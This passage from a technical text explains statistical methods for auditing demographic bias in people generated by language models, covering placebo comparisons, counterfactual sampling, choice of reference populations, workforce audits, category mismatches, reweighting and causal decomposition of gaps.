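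The methods can disagree about a real result. These are seven tests that Armstrong and colleagues report for their generated résumés, with the thresholds that each method would set:

| Difference tested | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages listed, by race | below 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Foreign work or education, by race | below 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Experience, Asian names | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
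| Experience, women | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Experience, extra term for Asian women | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| Job seniority, women | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.043 |
| Career gaps, women | about 0.26 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's method keeps only the first two findings, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four, including the finding that women had less experience. The regressions also contained terms for other groups, and counting those would make both methods stricter. The 2024 study's sex gap in experience was therefore weak evidence by itself.

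Even the first two rows need some care, because the tests behind them treat résumés with the same name as independent. Of the 80 résumés with Asian names, 11 listed Japanese as a language, but only one of the eight names, Kenji Yoshida, is Japanese. A different choice of Asian names could have changed that count considerably.

Guilbeault and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that theory guided all their tests. That is reasonable for three related gaps that they expected in advance, but not when an auditor searches a wide table for any difference between groups.

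A gap that fails to reach significance isn't necessarily zero either. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To find out what they could have missed, they planted artificial disparities in some of the data. Their analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. They also ran an equivalence test, which checked whether the data ruled out a gap as large as one in an earlier study. An auditor of generated people can also plant a disparity, for example by raising the incomes of a random half of the male names by $1,000, and check whether the analysis finds it.

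### Placebo gaps

A placebo comparison measures a gap between two groups that shouldn't differ. An auditor with 16 female names can split them into two sets of eight and calculate the age gap between the sets. If each set contains two names from each of the four ethnic groups, there are 648 ways to make the split. These placebo gaps show how large a difference can arise from the choice of names alone. Averages of eight names are noisier than averages of 16, so the auditor should divide the placebo gaps by √2 before comparing them with the sex gap. A sex gap of 1.6 years is convincing if the results rarely exceed 0.3 years, but not if they often exceed a year.

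Vohra and Ravikiran included such a test by giving all the candidates in some rankings names of the same race and sex and then assigning them to made-up groups. They also found a false gap in the part of their experiment where they reworded the instructions, because the Black and White applicants there had different applications. Applicants with Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared identical applications. In an audit of generated people, the equivalent check is whether each group has the same mix of occupations, prompt wordings and dates.

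If the prompt signals the group with a label, there are no names to split, so the placebo has to be another harmless change to the text. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted the word "standing" where other prompts had "White" or "Black". Across five models, scores changed by an average of −0.008 with "standing", 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", so adding a word can't by itself explain most of the change for "Black".

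Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used paraphrases as the baseline. A model's answer changed 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant compared with this baseline. Using the same method, they did confirm a gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from biographies.

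The share of changed answers isn't a good measure for generated people, since a generator writes a different person on every call, even when the prompt is the same. It also ignores direction. Suppose that rewording the prompt and changing "man" to "woman" each alter the incomes of equally many people. If the rewording raises some incomes and lowers others by equal amounts, while the change to "woman" lowers them more often than it raises them, only the second change produces a gap. An auditor should therefore compare the average gap from the demographic change with the average gap from the placebo rewording.

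### Pairing people through shared random draws

Much of the noise in a gap comes from the random draws that select each word. If one of the women is a surgeon and one of the men is a cashier, the difference may be due to chance. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe a way to control for this. They generate a person, change the sex or race in the text, and generate the rest again with the random draws from the first run.

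Their sampler uses the Gumbel-Max method. For every possible next token t with probability pₜ, it draws a random number uₜ from a fixed bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

log pₜ + uₜ

Over many draws, this selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. Take Dana's four possible jobs again, with invented probabilities for a man and one invented set of draws:

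| Job | Probability, woman | Probability, man | Shared draw | Total, woman | Total, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 63.7% | 40% | −0.2 | −0.65 | −1.12 |
| Nurse | 20.2% | 5% | 1.3 | **−0.30** | −1.70 |
| Bookkeeper | 14.2% | 25% | 0.4 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Pilot | 1.9% | 30% | 0.6 | −3.36 | **−0.60** |

The model makes Dana a nurse when she is described as a woman and a pilot when described as a man. The random draws are the same in both cases, so the change in occupation must come from the different probabilities. To keep the draws the same, the method stores the state of the random number generator at each token. Reusing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, isn't enough, because if the changed text has a different number of tokens, every later draw moves to the wrong position. The auditor has to control the sampler, which usually means running an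 open-weight model.

Pairing can make an estimate much more precise. If the incomes within pairs have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error is half what it would be without pairing, the same improvement as generating four times as many people. Pairing doesn't add names, occupations or prompt wordings, so the limits from clustering remain.

Chatzi and colleagues tried the method on fictional census records generated by Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, children, occupation, income and education, in that order. After discarding people with no income, they had 114 from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed each person's sex and measured two effects on income. For the total effect, they let everything listed after sex change. For the direct effect, they kept the other original facts through occupation and regenerated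 only the income. Education wasn't held fixed because it came after income.

With Llama, changing men to women left most of their incomes the same or lower, and changing women to men left most the same or higher. Comparing medians would not have revealed these changes, because the original women and men had the same median income. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. In Ministral's records, changing American Indian and Native Hawaiian people to any other race raised their education level, while changing Asian people to any other race lowered it. Changing Asian people to Black also shifted their occupations from science and technology towards the humanities.

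These results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the models. The researchers made only three requests per model, each for 50 people, and people generated in the same request aren't independent of each other. Discarding people without an income could also hide a gap if it removed more women than men.

The pairing rests on an assumption that no data can test, because many samplers produce the same probabilities but match people differently. If the decoder that chose Dana's job with a single number between 0 and 1 draws 0.68, Dana is still a nurse as a woman but becomes a bookkeeper as a man. For the man, numbers below 0.40 give teacher, those from 0.40 to 0.45 give nurse, and those from 0.45 to 0.70 give bookkeeper. With the Gumbel-Max sampler, the same nurse became a pilot as a man.

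Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel-Max for its counterfactual stability. If the first run chose a token, the second run can switch to another only if the other token's probability has risen relative to the first one's. For example, if the first run chose "nurse", and the probability of "nurse" rises from 60% to 70% while its only alternative falls from 40% to 30%, the second run also chooses "nurse". This keeps the two lives as similar as the probabilities allow, which is a sensible convention but not a fact about the model. Top-p sampling can break counterfactual stability.

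The choice of sampler doesn't affect the average gap, because over many people each group's distribution of jobs is the same under both samplers. It can change findings about individuals, such as the finding that most incomes stayed the same or moved in one direction. An auditor who reports such findings should repeat the analysis with another sampler.

Comparisons between paired people also need a control, because changing a name can alter a generated life even when the sex and the random draws stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, Llama wrote about Captain Lyra, who reaches a legendary island and loses everything she loves. With her name changed to Maeve, another woman's name, and the same random draws, the story began identically, but Captain Maeve was reunited with her lost love. An auditor who swaps female names for male ones should therefore also swap female names for other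 female names, and check that the female-to-male swaps change the average more.

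## Choosing what to compare the population with

When Zheng and colleagues asked six language models for a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0% of real chief executive jobs and make up 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between the sexes would be 50%. An auditor can measure the gap between generated women and men without outside data, but needs an outside standard to decide whether too many of the chief executives are women.

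The lowest result here, 23 women out of 30, is above all three figures, so women are overrepresented by any of them. A model that chose women half the time would reach 23 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The choice of standard changes only the size of the excess, which is 44 to 67 percentage points against the workforce and 27 to 50 against residents. For other jobs, it can also change the direction. About 36% of American software developers are Asian, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only about 6% of residents are. If a model made 20% of its software developers Asian, that would be 16 points too few compared with the workforce and 14 too many compared with residents.

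### References, comparators and targets

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three roles for a set of figures. A reference is a record of a real population, such as the 33.0% of chief executives who are women. It becomes a comparator when an auditor subtracts it from the model's 77%. It becomes a target only if the auditor gives reasons why the model ought to produce that share. A survey's accuracy makes it a good reference, but isn't a reason to expect fictional chief executives to match it.

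The researchers go through thirteen of the usual definitions of fairness, and none provides a target to compare the population with. Equalized odds, for example, compares error rates between groups, such as how often a bank refuses loans to people who would have repaid them. A fictional chief executive has no true sex for the model to get wrong, so there are no errors to compare.

They propose that an auditor make four commitments, in order, before calling anything a target. Their own benchmark, AP-Bench, makes them as follows:

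| Commitment | What the auditor must decide | AP-Bench's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Object and use | What the shares describe and why they matter | Main characters in invented texts set in a present-day country, and how often each group appears in a role |
| Population | Which real people count, and on what grounds | Residents of the country |
| Allocation | How much weight each of them gets | The same for every person |
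| Measurement | Which source and categories to use | Official or survey figures for residents |

If an auditor can't defend one of these choices, the procedure ends without a target. The auditor also has to argue that a smaller distance from the target is fairer before treating the distance as a finding of unfairness. A model could match the target exactly and still write every Black doctor as the same stereotype.

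### Four possible standards

Workforce figures are the obvious choice when the prompt names a job. They suit someone who is simulating a current or historical workforce, and comparing a model with them shows whether it exaggerates existing segregation. But they combine the results of schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination without showing how much each contributed, and a model that must match them has to reproduce all of those results. Zheng and colleagues therefore accept workforce figures as a target only when the stated purpose is to represent the workforce accurately. That seems right for fiction in general, although some writers who ask for "a CEO in the United States" do want a typical one.

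For ordinary requests, the researchers compare the generated characters with the resident population. They argue that the prompt sets the character in a country, so the presence or absence of the people who live there is what matters, and that each resident should count equally unless there is a reason to favour some. The target is then the same for every role, so about half of the nurses, truck drivers and chief executives should be women. The makeup of the real workforce doesn't matter, because nobody is hiring these characters. The weak point is the premise about residence, which the researchers admit doesn't follow from the prompt's wording. Citizens, the intended readers or speakers of a language could be the relevant population instead. The target can also produce characters who look odd to a user, such as a lecturer who wants realistic hospital scenes and may not want half the nurses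 to be men.

Equal shares need no population data and keep small groups visible, which is useful for testing whether software works for everyone. But the shares depend on how the auditor divides people into categories. The American figures in AP-Bench have eight racial and ethnic categories, so each would get 12.5%. That is close to the 12.1% of residents who are Black, but far above the 0.2% who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and far below the 57.8% who are non-Hispanic White. With four categories, the target for Black characters would double to 25%.

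The remaining option is to have no target. No single invented person is an error, and an auditor can report the population's composition, its entropy and the groups that never appear without claiming to know the correct shares. This is enough to describe a model or compare it with another, but not to judge whether 100% women among chief executives is a success or a failure. An auditor who treats higher entropy as better is using equal shares as a target without arguing for them, since entropy is highest when all categories are equally common.

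The best standard depends on what people will use the generated population for, and a general-purpose model has many uses. A sensible practice is to compare the population with both the workforce and resident figures, and to call either one a target only for a named use.

### Measuring the distance

With two categories, an auditor can simply subtract one share from another. For more categories, AP-Bench uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

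JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where P is the generated distribution, Q the comparator and H the Shannon entropy in bits. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose all the generated chief executives are women and the comparator is 50% women. The average of the two distributions is 75% women and 25% men, which has an entropy of 0.811. The generated distribution has an entropy of 0 and the comparator an entropy of 1, so the divergence is 0.811 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.311. The same calculation for the lowest and highest shares in the opening example gives:

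| Women among generated chief executives | Against workforce (33.0%) | Against residents (49.8%) | Against equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The divergence doesn't grow in proportion to the difference in shares. Against equal shares, a difference of 27 percentage points gives a divergence of 0.06, and a difference of 50 points gives 0.31. The divergence also doesn't show which group is overrepresented, because a model that generated only men would score the same 0.31 as one that generated only women. An auditor should therefore publish the shares along with the divergence.

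### What AP-Bench found

AP-Bench contains 51,840 texts from six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.7-Max. The prompts cover twelve places and six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner), and ask for either a short story or a character description. Half the prompts leave demographics out, and the other half ask for all four attributes without suggesting any values. Each model generated 30 texts for every combination.

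The main score averages the divergence for race, religion and sexual orientation, using only the prompts that asked for them. It ranged from 0.508 for Gemini to 0.606 for Qwen. Because of random sampling, even a model that matched the target perfectly would score above zero, but rarely above 0.033, so chance can't explain these results. The results are narrower than the opening example suggests. The main score leaves out gender, and few people who want a story about a cleaner ask for the cleaner's religion and sexual orientation. A model may invent different people when it has to mention both. On prompts that didn't ask for demographics, the researchers could score only gender, and the divergence ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT.

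Zheng and colleagues then replaced the resident-based targets with equal shares and scored the same texts again. Each model's average score fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, and the ranking barely changed, with Claude and Qwen swapping the last two places. The scores for individual combinations of attribute, place, role and format changed far more, by 0.279 to 0.355 on average. Some rose and others fell, so the changes partly cancelled out in the averages.

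A model's score for sexual orientation can change greatly depending on the comparison used. In the American target, 94.3% of people are straight. A model that made every character straight would score 0.03 against that target, which is almost perfect, but 0.55 against equal shares for the four categories, which is about as far off as the six models are on average. AP-Bench therefore supports a ranking of models better than it supports a claim that a model shows too few people of a particular group in a particular role.

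An audit's result can depend on the prompt as well as the comparator. In a preliminary test of one DeepSeek model, 68.4% of the characters were women when the prompts were in English, and 43.2% were women when matching prompts were in Chinese. Compared with a target of 50%, the model would appear to generate too many women in English and too few in Chinese.

### An audit against workforce figures

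The largest of these comparisons uses the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium the prompt "Generate a profile for: [occupation] in the United States" for 41 occupations. For each occupation, they collected 1,000 profiles from DeepSeek and 10,000 from each of the other models. That makes about 1.27 million profiles, fewer than the 1.5 million reported in the abstract but far more than the analysis needs. They compared the profiles with official workforce data for 2023, which they treat as a description and not as a standard of fairness.

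In most occupations, the models gave nearly everyone the same gender. In the median occupation, the share of profiles with the most common gender (the top-1 share) was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. The average entropy of gender was between 0.15 and 0.45 bits, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. Race varied more, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits for Gemini, close to the workforce figure, and between 0.62 and 0.83 for the others. But Gemini still made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, compared with 52% in Bureau of Labor Statistics data.

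In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the generated population was the minority in reality. Women were the generated majority in 20 of those 27. Women are 23% of real chefs, but between 59% and 100% of the generated ones. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce data.

The researchers separated two patterns across occupations, a uniform shift and a stereotype slope. Each occupation is a point on a chart, with the real share of women on the horizontal axis and the generated share on the vertical axis. If the model copied the workforce, all the points would lie on the diagonal. The researchers fitted a curve to the points with a logistic regression. The shift is the curve's height above or below the diagonal at the median occupation, where about 36% of real workers are women. The slope is the curve's steepness.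 If the curve is steeper than the diagonal, the model exaggerates existing differences, making female-dominated jobs more female and male-dominated jobs more male.

The table gives the shift in percentage points for each model and for all four pooled. The last two columns give the pooled slope relative to the diagonal, where a positive number means exaggeration, and the simple average of the differences across occupations:

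| Group | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral | DeepSeek | Pooled shift | Pooled slope | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +10.7 | −7.6 | +6.9 | +9.1 | −6.1 | +0.17 | Slightly positive |
| White | −23.7 | −44.3 | −34.6 | −17.7 | −32.1 | +1.13 | −31 |
| Black | −10.9 | −10.8 | −11.1 | −10.6 | −10.8 | −0.89 | −9 |
| Hispanic | +4.7 | +6.8 | +12.5 | −0.5 | +9.4 | +0.43 | +17 |
| Asian | −2.8 | +12.6 | −4.1 | −3.7 | +3.4 | +2.10 | +12 |

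The figures for Asian workers show why the separation is useful. On average, their generated share is 12 percentage points too high, but at the median occupation three of the four models generate too few Asian workers. The excess comes largely from occupations where a model makes nearly everyone Asian. Among the biologists Mistral generates, for example, the Asian share is 87 points above the real one. For Black workers, the slope is well below the diagonal. The models leave them out of most occupations and include them in a few, such as the security guards and bus drivers GPT-4 generates, so the low slope isn't a sign of balance.

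### The sign of the shift for women

The pooled shift for women is −6.1 points, although three of the four models have positive shifts. Van der Linden and colleagues don't explain this, and their conclusion lists women among the overrepresented groups. A simple average of the four models' shifts would be +4.8. For a weighted average to be −6.1, Gemini would need about nine tenths of the weight, but it supplied only about a third of the profiles.

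The estimation method is a more likely cause. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that strongly influence the curve. It may have given less weight to occupations such as chef, where the models turned a male majority into a female one. The appendix also contains ordinary regressions without this adjustment. Converted to percentage points, their results put women above their workforce share in all four models, by 1 to 11 points. Gemini's figure is about +1 instead of −7.6.

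The published significance levels test whether the curve passes through 50% at the median occupation, but the relevant figure is the actual share of women, 36%. Tested against 36%, none of the four ordinary estimates shows a clear difference, and the strongest, GPT-4's, is 1.9 standard errors away. The audit therefore doesn't establish whether the models generate too many or too few women in a typical occupation. There is better evidence that they exaggerate the segregation of women and men, since the curve is steeper than the diagonal for every model, though only barely for Gemini.

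### Almost no pay gap within occupations

The same audit compared salaries. In the official data, men earn more than women in the same occupation, with a median difference of $7,592. The median difference was $0 in three of the models and $750 in Gemini. Male software developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, but three of the models generated the same salary for both.

The models generated each person's gender before the salary, so the salary could have depended on gender, but it seems to have depended on the job instead. The models ranked the occupations by pay fairly accurately, although GPT-4 overstated chief executives' pay by 132% and Gemini by 1,425%.

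This result covers only part of the workforce. The comparison included an occupation only if the official data listed earnings for both sexes and the model had generated both men and women in that occupation, which left 11 to 24 occupations per model. Equal pay within occupations also doesn't imply equal pay overall. If a model makes all its electricians men and all its childcare workers women, the men will earn more on average even though neither job has a pay gap. The eight people from Ohio had a pay gap of $20,000 partly because the women and men had different jobs.

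### When the categories don't match

The racial results have a more serious problem, because the official figures and the generated data use different categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains that most of the agency's labour force publications count Hispanic people within the White, Black and Asian groups and then again as Hispanic, so the shares don't add up to 100%. The prompt in the occupational audit allowed several labels per person, but fewer than 1% of the generated people had more than one.

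Take an occupation with 100 workers: 60 non-Hispanic White, 10 Black and 30 Hispanic, of whom 25 are also recorded as White. Suppose a model copies these workers perfectly but gives each a single label:

| Group | Official share | Share in a perfect copy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85% | 60% | −25 points |
| Black | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Hispanic | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Total | 125% | 100% | −25 points |

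The audit would report a shortage of 25 points for White workers, although the model had made no mistake.

The effect is large in real data too. In 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 76% of the American labour force as White and 19% as Hispanic, and 89% of the Hispanic workers were also White. These White Hispanic workers made up about 17% of the labour force (89% of 19%), so a simulated population that matched the labour force perfectly but labelled them only as Hispanic would appear to have about 17 percentage points too few White workers.

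The effect on the 41 occupations is harder to determine, but the audit's averages allow a rough estimate. The four racial differences, −31, −9, +17 and +12, add up to −11. If nearly every generated person has exactly one of the four labels, the official shares must add up to about 111% on average, compared with 115% for the whole labour force. The overlap is therefore probably a little smaller in these occupations, and the mismatch would account for roughly 11 to 17 of the missing 31 points.

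That leaves a shortage of about 14 to 20 points, so the models probably generate too few White workers, but the published figure considerably overstates the shortage. DeepSeek's shift of −17.7 points could come almost entirely from the difference in categories, but Gemini's shift of −44.3 points is too large for that. The other groups' results hardly change. The official Hispanic share already includes every Hispanic worker, and only 5% of Hispanic workers are also counted as Black, so excluding them would lower the Black share of the labour force by about one point.

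The claim about mixed-race people is much weaker. Van der Linden and colleagues report a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity", with shortages of 10 to 40 points. They estimated the real share by adding up the four official shares and subtracting 100. In the example above, that makes 25% of workers mixed-race, when those 25 people are simply Hispanic and White. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also puts people who report two or more races in a separate group, outside the White, Black and Asian totals, so the excess over 100% comes from Hispanic people who are also counted in a racial group.

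People of two or more races made up 2% of the labour force in 2023. Fewer than 1% of the generated people had more than one label, so the models may well underrepresent this group, but only by one or two percentage points. According to the audit's appendix, Hispanic workers account for most of the overlap, yet the main text presents the result as the erasure of a group.

An auditor can avoid the mismatch by asking for Hispanic ethnicity and race in separate fields, to match the official categories, or by using a reference whose categories don't overlap. AP-Bench does the latter for the United States, with separate figures for Hispanic people and for non-Hispanic people of each race. If only overlapping figures are available, the auditor can roughly correct an occupation's White share by subtracting 89% of its Hispanic share. This assumes that Hispanic workers in that occupation identify as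 White as often as Hispanic workers in general.

Adding up the shares would have revealed the problem before any comparison with a model. If the reference shares total more than 100% and the generated ones don't, the two sets of categories are different.

### The date of the reference and the people it counts

Even when the categories match, two official sources can lead to different conclusions. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million records from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, where a statistical model assigns attributes such as age and sex and a language model then writes the descriptions. They divided the records into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and compared the share in each cell with official figures.

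Their measure was the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares for cell i. With two categories it is just the difference in shares, so 77% women against 33% gives 0.44. With more categories, it is the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup made up of these cells. The same dataset produced these distances:

| Reference | Distance | Largest possible error in a subgroup's share |
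|---|---|---|
| Registered residents, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 1.81 points |
| Registered residents, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 0.75 points |
| 2024 census, including foreign residents | 0.0142 | 1.42 points |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.0056 | 0.56 points |

A million random draws from the official distribution would be about 0.005 away from it on average. So the dataset is almost as close to the 2024 census of Korean nationals as a random sample of those nationals would be. This doesn't prove that the dataset's makers used that census, and they don't state which tables they used.

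The choice of comparison date could have led an auditor to mistake a change in the population for an error by the generator. People aged 70 and over make up 15.17% of the dataset, close to their 15.20% share of registered residents in January 2025. By April 2026 their share had risen to 16.30%. Compared with that later figure, the dataset seems to underrepresent them, and the error is the largest for any age group. Between the two dates, the official distribution moved by 0.0160, more than twice the dataset's distance from the January 2025 distribution.

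A difference of one or two percentage points between references is irrelevant for a language model that makes 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, but for datasets designed to match official figures, the choice of reference can account for most of the error. An auditor should state the date of the reference and whom it includes, and choose both to suit the population the data is meant to represent. Korean election polls, for instance, are meant to represent the electorate, so registered residents are a better basis than a census that includes foreigners.

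### Reweighting

A researcher who wants to use a generated population can correct its composition by counting some people more than others. The simplest method, cell poststratification, gives each person this weight:

weight = share of the cell in the reference / share of the cell in the generated population

Suppose a model generates 100 chief executives, 77 of them women, and the researcher wants to match the workforce share of 33%. Each woman gets a weight of 0.33 / 0.77 ≈ 0.43 and each man a weight of 0.67 / 0.23 ≈ 2.91. The weighted population is then 33% women.

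The correction has a cost, because the results now depend heavily on 23 men. The effective sample size is

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each person's weight. Here it is about 48, so the 100 weighted people give about as precise an average as 48 unweighted ones. If the model had made all 100 chief executives women, no weights could have helped, since there would be no men to count more.

With several attributes, a researcher may know the totals for each attribute but not for every combination. Raking needs only those totals. It adjusts the weights until the sexes match the reference, then does the same for ages and provinces, and repeats the cycle until all three match at once. When Song and Hong raked the Korean data to the April 2026 figures, the distance fell from 0.0181 to 0.0073. It didn't reach zero because some combinations, such as young women in Gyeonggi province, still had the wrong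 share. Poststratification removed the distance completely, since all 204 cells contained at least 246 records. When they used single years of age instead of six age groups, 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty, so poststratification could no longer match the reference exactly.

The weights in the Korean case ranged only from 0.87 to 1.24 because the data was already close to the reference. The audits of language models found far larger errors and many missing groups, so reweighting the models' output would often depend on a handful of generated people or fail altogether.

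Weighting also doesn't change the people in the population. If all 23 male chief executives are founders of software companies, the weighted population will have the right number of men but far too many software founders. Matching sex, age and province doesn't correct education, marital status or the written descriptions either. An audit should start with the unweighted composition, because someone who asks the model for a chief executive gets the unweighted output.

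## Tracing a gap to its sources

Comparing a generator's output with real figures shows how much they differ, but not where the difference comes from. In the American drug-use survey, Black and Hispanic adults are slightly less likely than White adults to have used marijuana in the past month, even though they are younger on average and young people use more. A generator that ignored age could still match this gap if it happened to give each race the right rate of marijuana use. Plečko's method can distinguish such cases by splitting the gap according to how race is connected to marijuana use. It then replaces the real world with the generator one piece at a time and measures what changes.

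### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The method needs a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second. Plečko takes the diagram from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), an earlier work with Elias Bareinboim. It has four kinds of variable. X is the group. Z stands for background variables, such as age, which are associated with the group but not caused by it. W stands for intermediate variables, such as education, which depend on the group and the background. Y is the outcome, which depends on all the others. The three surveys fit the diagram like this:

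| Survey | Groups (X) | Background (Z) | Intermediate (W) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | Black or Hispanic, White | Age, sex | Education, income | Marijuana use in the past month |
| Health | Black or Hispanic, White | Age, sex | Education, income, body mass index, exercise | Diabetes |
| Census | Women, men | Age, race, region | Education, working hours, type of employer | Salary below $50,000 |

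The direct effect is the part of the gap that runs straight from group to outcome. The indirect effect runs through the intermediate variables, and the spurious effect comes from the background variables. A spurious effect is a real difference between the groups, but in the diagram the group doesn't cause it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of White graduates aged 35 or over use marijuana. Being under 35 adds 10 points, having no degree adds 5, and belonging to the minority group takes off 4. Among White people, 40% are under 35 and 50% have a degree. In the minority group, 60% are under 35 and 30% have a degree. The gap then splits in three steps:

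| Population | Share using marijuana | Change |
|---|---|---|
| White people as they are | 16.5% | |
| The same people with only their race changed | 12.5% | −4 (direct) |
| The same people with their education changed to match | 13.5% | +1 (indirect) |
| The minority group, with its own ages | 15.5% | +2 (spurious) |

The total gap is −1 point, which hides a direct effect four times as large.

For the general definitions, let x₀ be White people (or men) and x₁ the minority group (or women). Write Y(x, W(x′)) for the outcome a person would have if their group were x but their intermediate variables took the values they would have had in group x′. Then

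direct = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₀, W(x₀)) | x₀]

indirect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀]

spurious = E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₁] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₁)) | x₀]

Adding the three effects cancels the middle terms and leaves the average outcome in group x₁ minus the average in group x₀, which is the total gap. Plečko formally defines the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀, so he reverses their signs when he reports results. A positive reported number always means that the effect makes the outcome more common in the minority group or among women.

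These are the real effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Diabetes | +5.7 ± 2.0 | +2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 | +3.2 |
| Salary below $50,000 | +10.4 ± 1.9 | +0.3 ± 1.3 | +0.5 ± 2.7 | +11.2 |

Diabetes shows why the split is useful. The total gap is only 3.2 points because the minority respondents are younger, which lowers their risk and offsets most of the 8.4 points from the other two effects.

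A direct effect includes every connection that doesn't run through a recorded variable, so it isn't necessarily discrimination. For example, the census analysis leaves out occupation, so if women and men with the same education work in differently paid jobs, the resulting difference in pay counts as direct.

### Replacing real mechanisms with generated ones

A mechanism is the rule by which a variable takes its value from its causes. The real world has a mechanism for marijuana use, and a generator has another. Plečko adds a switch variable, S, to the diagram to mark which of the two is in force. There are separate switches for the outcome, for the intermediate variables, and for the group and background variables together. He turns them from real to generated in that order, which gives four datasets. For the drug-use survey they are:

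| Dataset | Race, age and sex | Education and income | Marijuana use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Survey | Survey | Survey |
| Outcome replaced | Survey | Survey | Generator |
| Outcome and intermediate variables replaced | Survey | Generator | Generator |
| Everything replaced | Generator | Generator | Generator |

The only change to the story prompt is that facts move from its list of known facts to its list of unknown ones. With ten generators, three surveys and 8,192 people per dataset, the study needed 737,280 stories.

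Replacing only the outcome tests the model's decisions, since the model receives every other fact about a person and supplies the outcome. Causal studies of fairness in machine learning have mostly dealt with this case, and Plečko proves that his method then gives zero for the other two replacements. Generating the third dataset resembles an ordinary request for a life story about someone of a stated race, age and sex. In the fourth, the model also determines how many people belong to each group.

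Comparing neighbouring datasets shows how much each replacement changes each effect. Three effects and three replacements give nine changes, which add up to the difference between the real gap and the generated one.

The definitions involve people nobody can observe, such as White people whose race alone has changed. If the diagram is correct, however, ordinary frequencies are enough to calculate the averages:

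average = Σ E(Y | x_Y, z, w) × P(w | x_W, z) × P(z | x_Z)

The sum runs over all combinations of background values z and intermediate values w. Each of the three factors has its own group and its own switch, which sets whether the factor comes from the survey or the generator. The 12.5% in the invented example combines the minority group's rates of marijuana use with White people's education and ages. The formula is called an identification result because it expresses an unobservable quantity in terms of observable ones.

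### The doubly robust estimator

Even 8,192 people are too few to cover every combination of age, sex, education and income, so the method has to estimate the averages. Regression and weighting can both estimate how often White people would use marijuana if only their race changed. In regression, a program learns from minority respondents how use depends on those four traits, then predicts use for the White respondents. In weighting, the program averages the actual answers of minority respondents, giving more weight to those whose traits are typical of White people.

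Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, describe how to combine the two:

estimate = average prediction + weighted average of (actual answer − prediction)

Suppose the regression predicts 11.5% in the invented example, and the weighted minority respondents use marijuana 1 percentage point more often than it predicts for them. The combined estimate is then 12.5%. The estimator is called doubly robust because only the regression or the weights have to be right. If the regression is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights are, and if the weights are right, the weighted average error corrects the regression's prediction. Plečko's version adds a similar correction for the intermediate variables.

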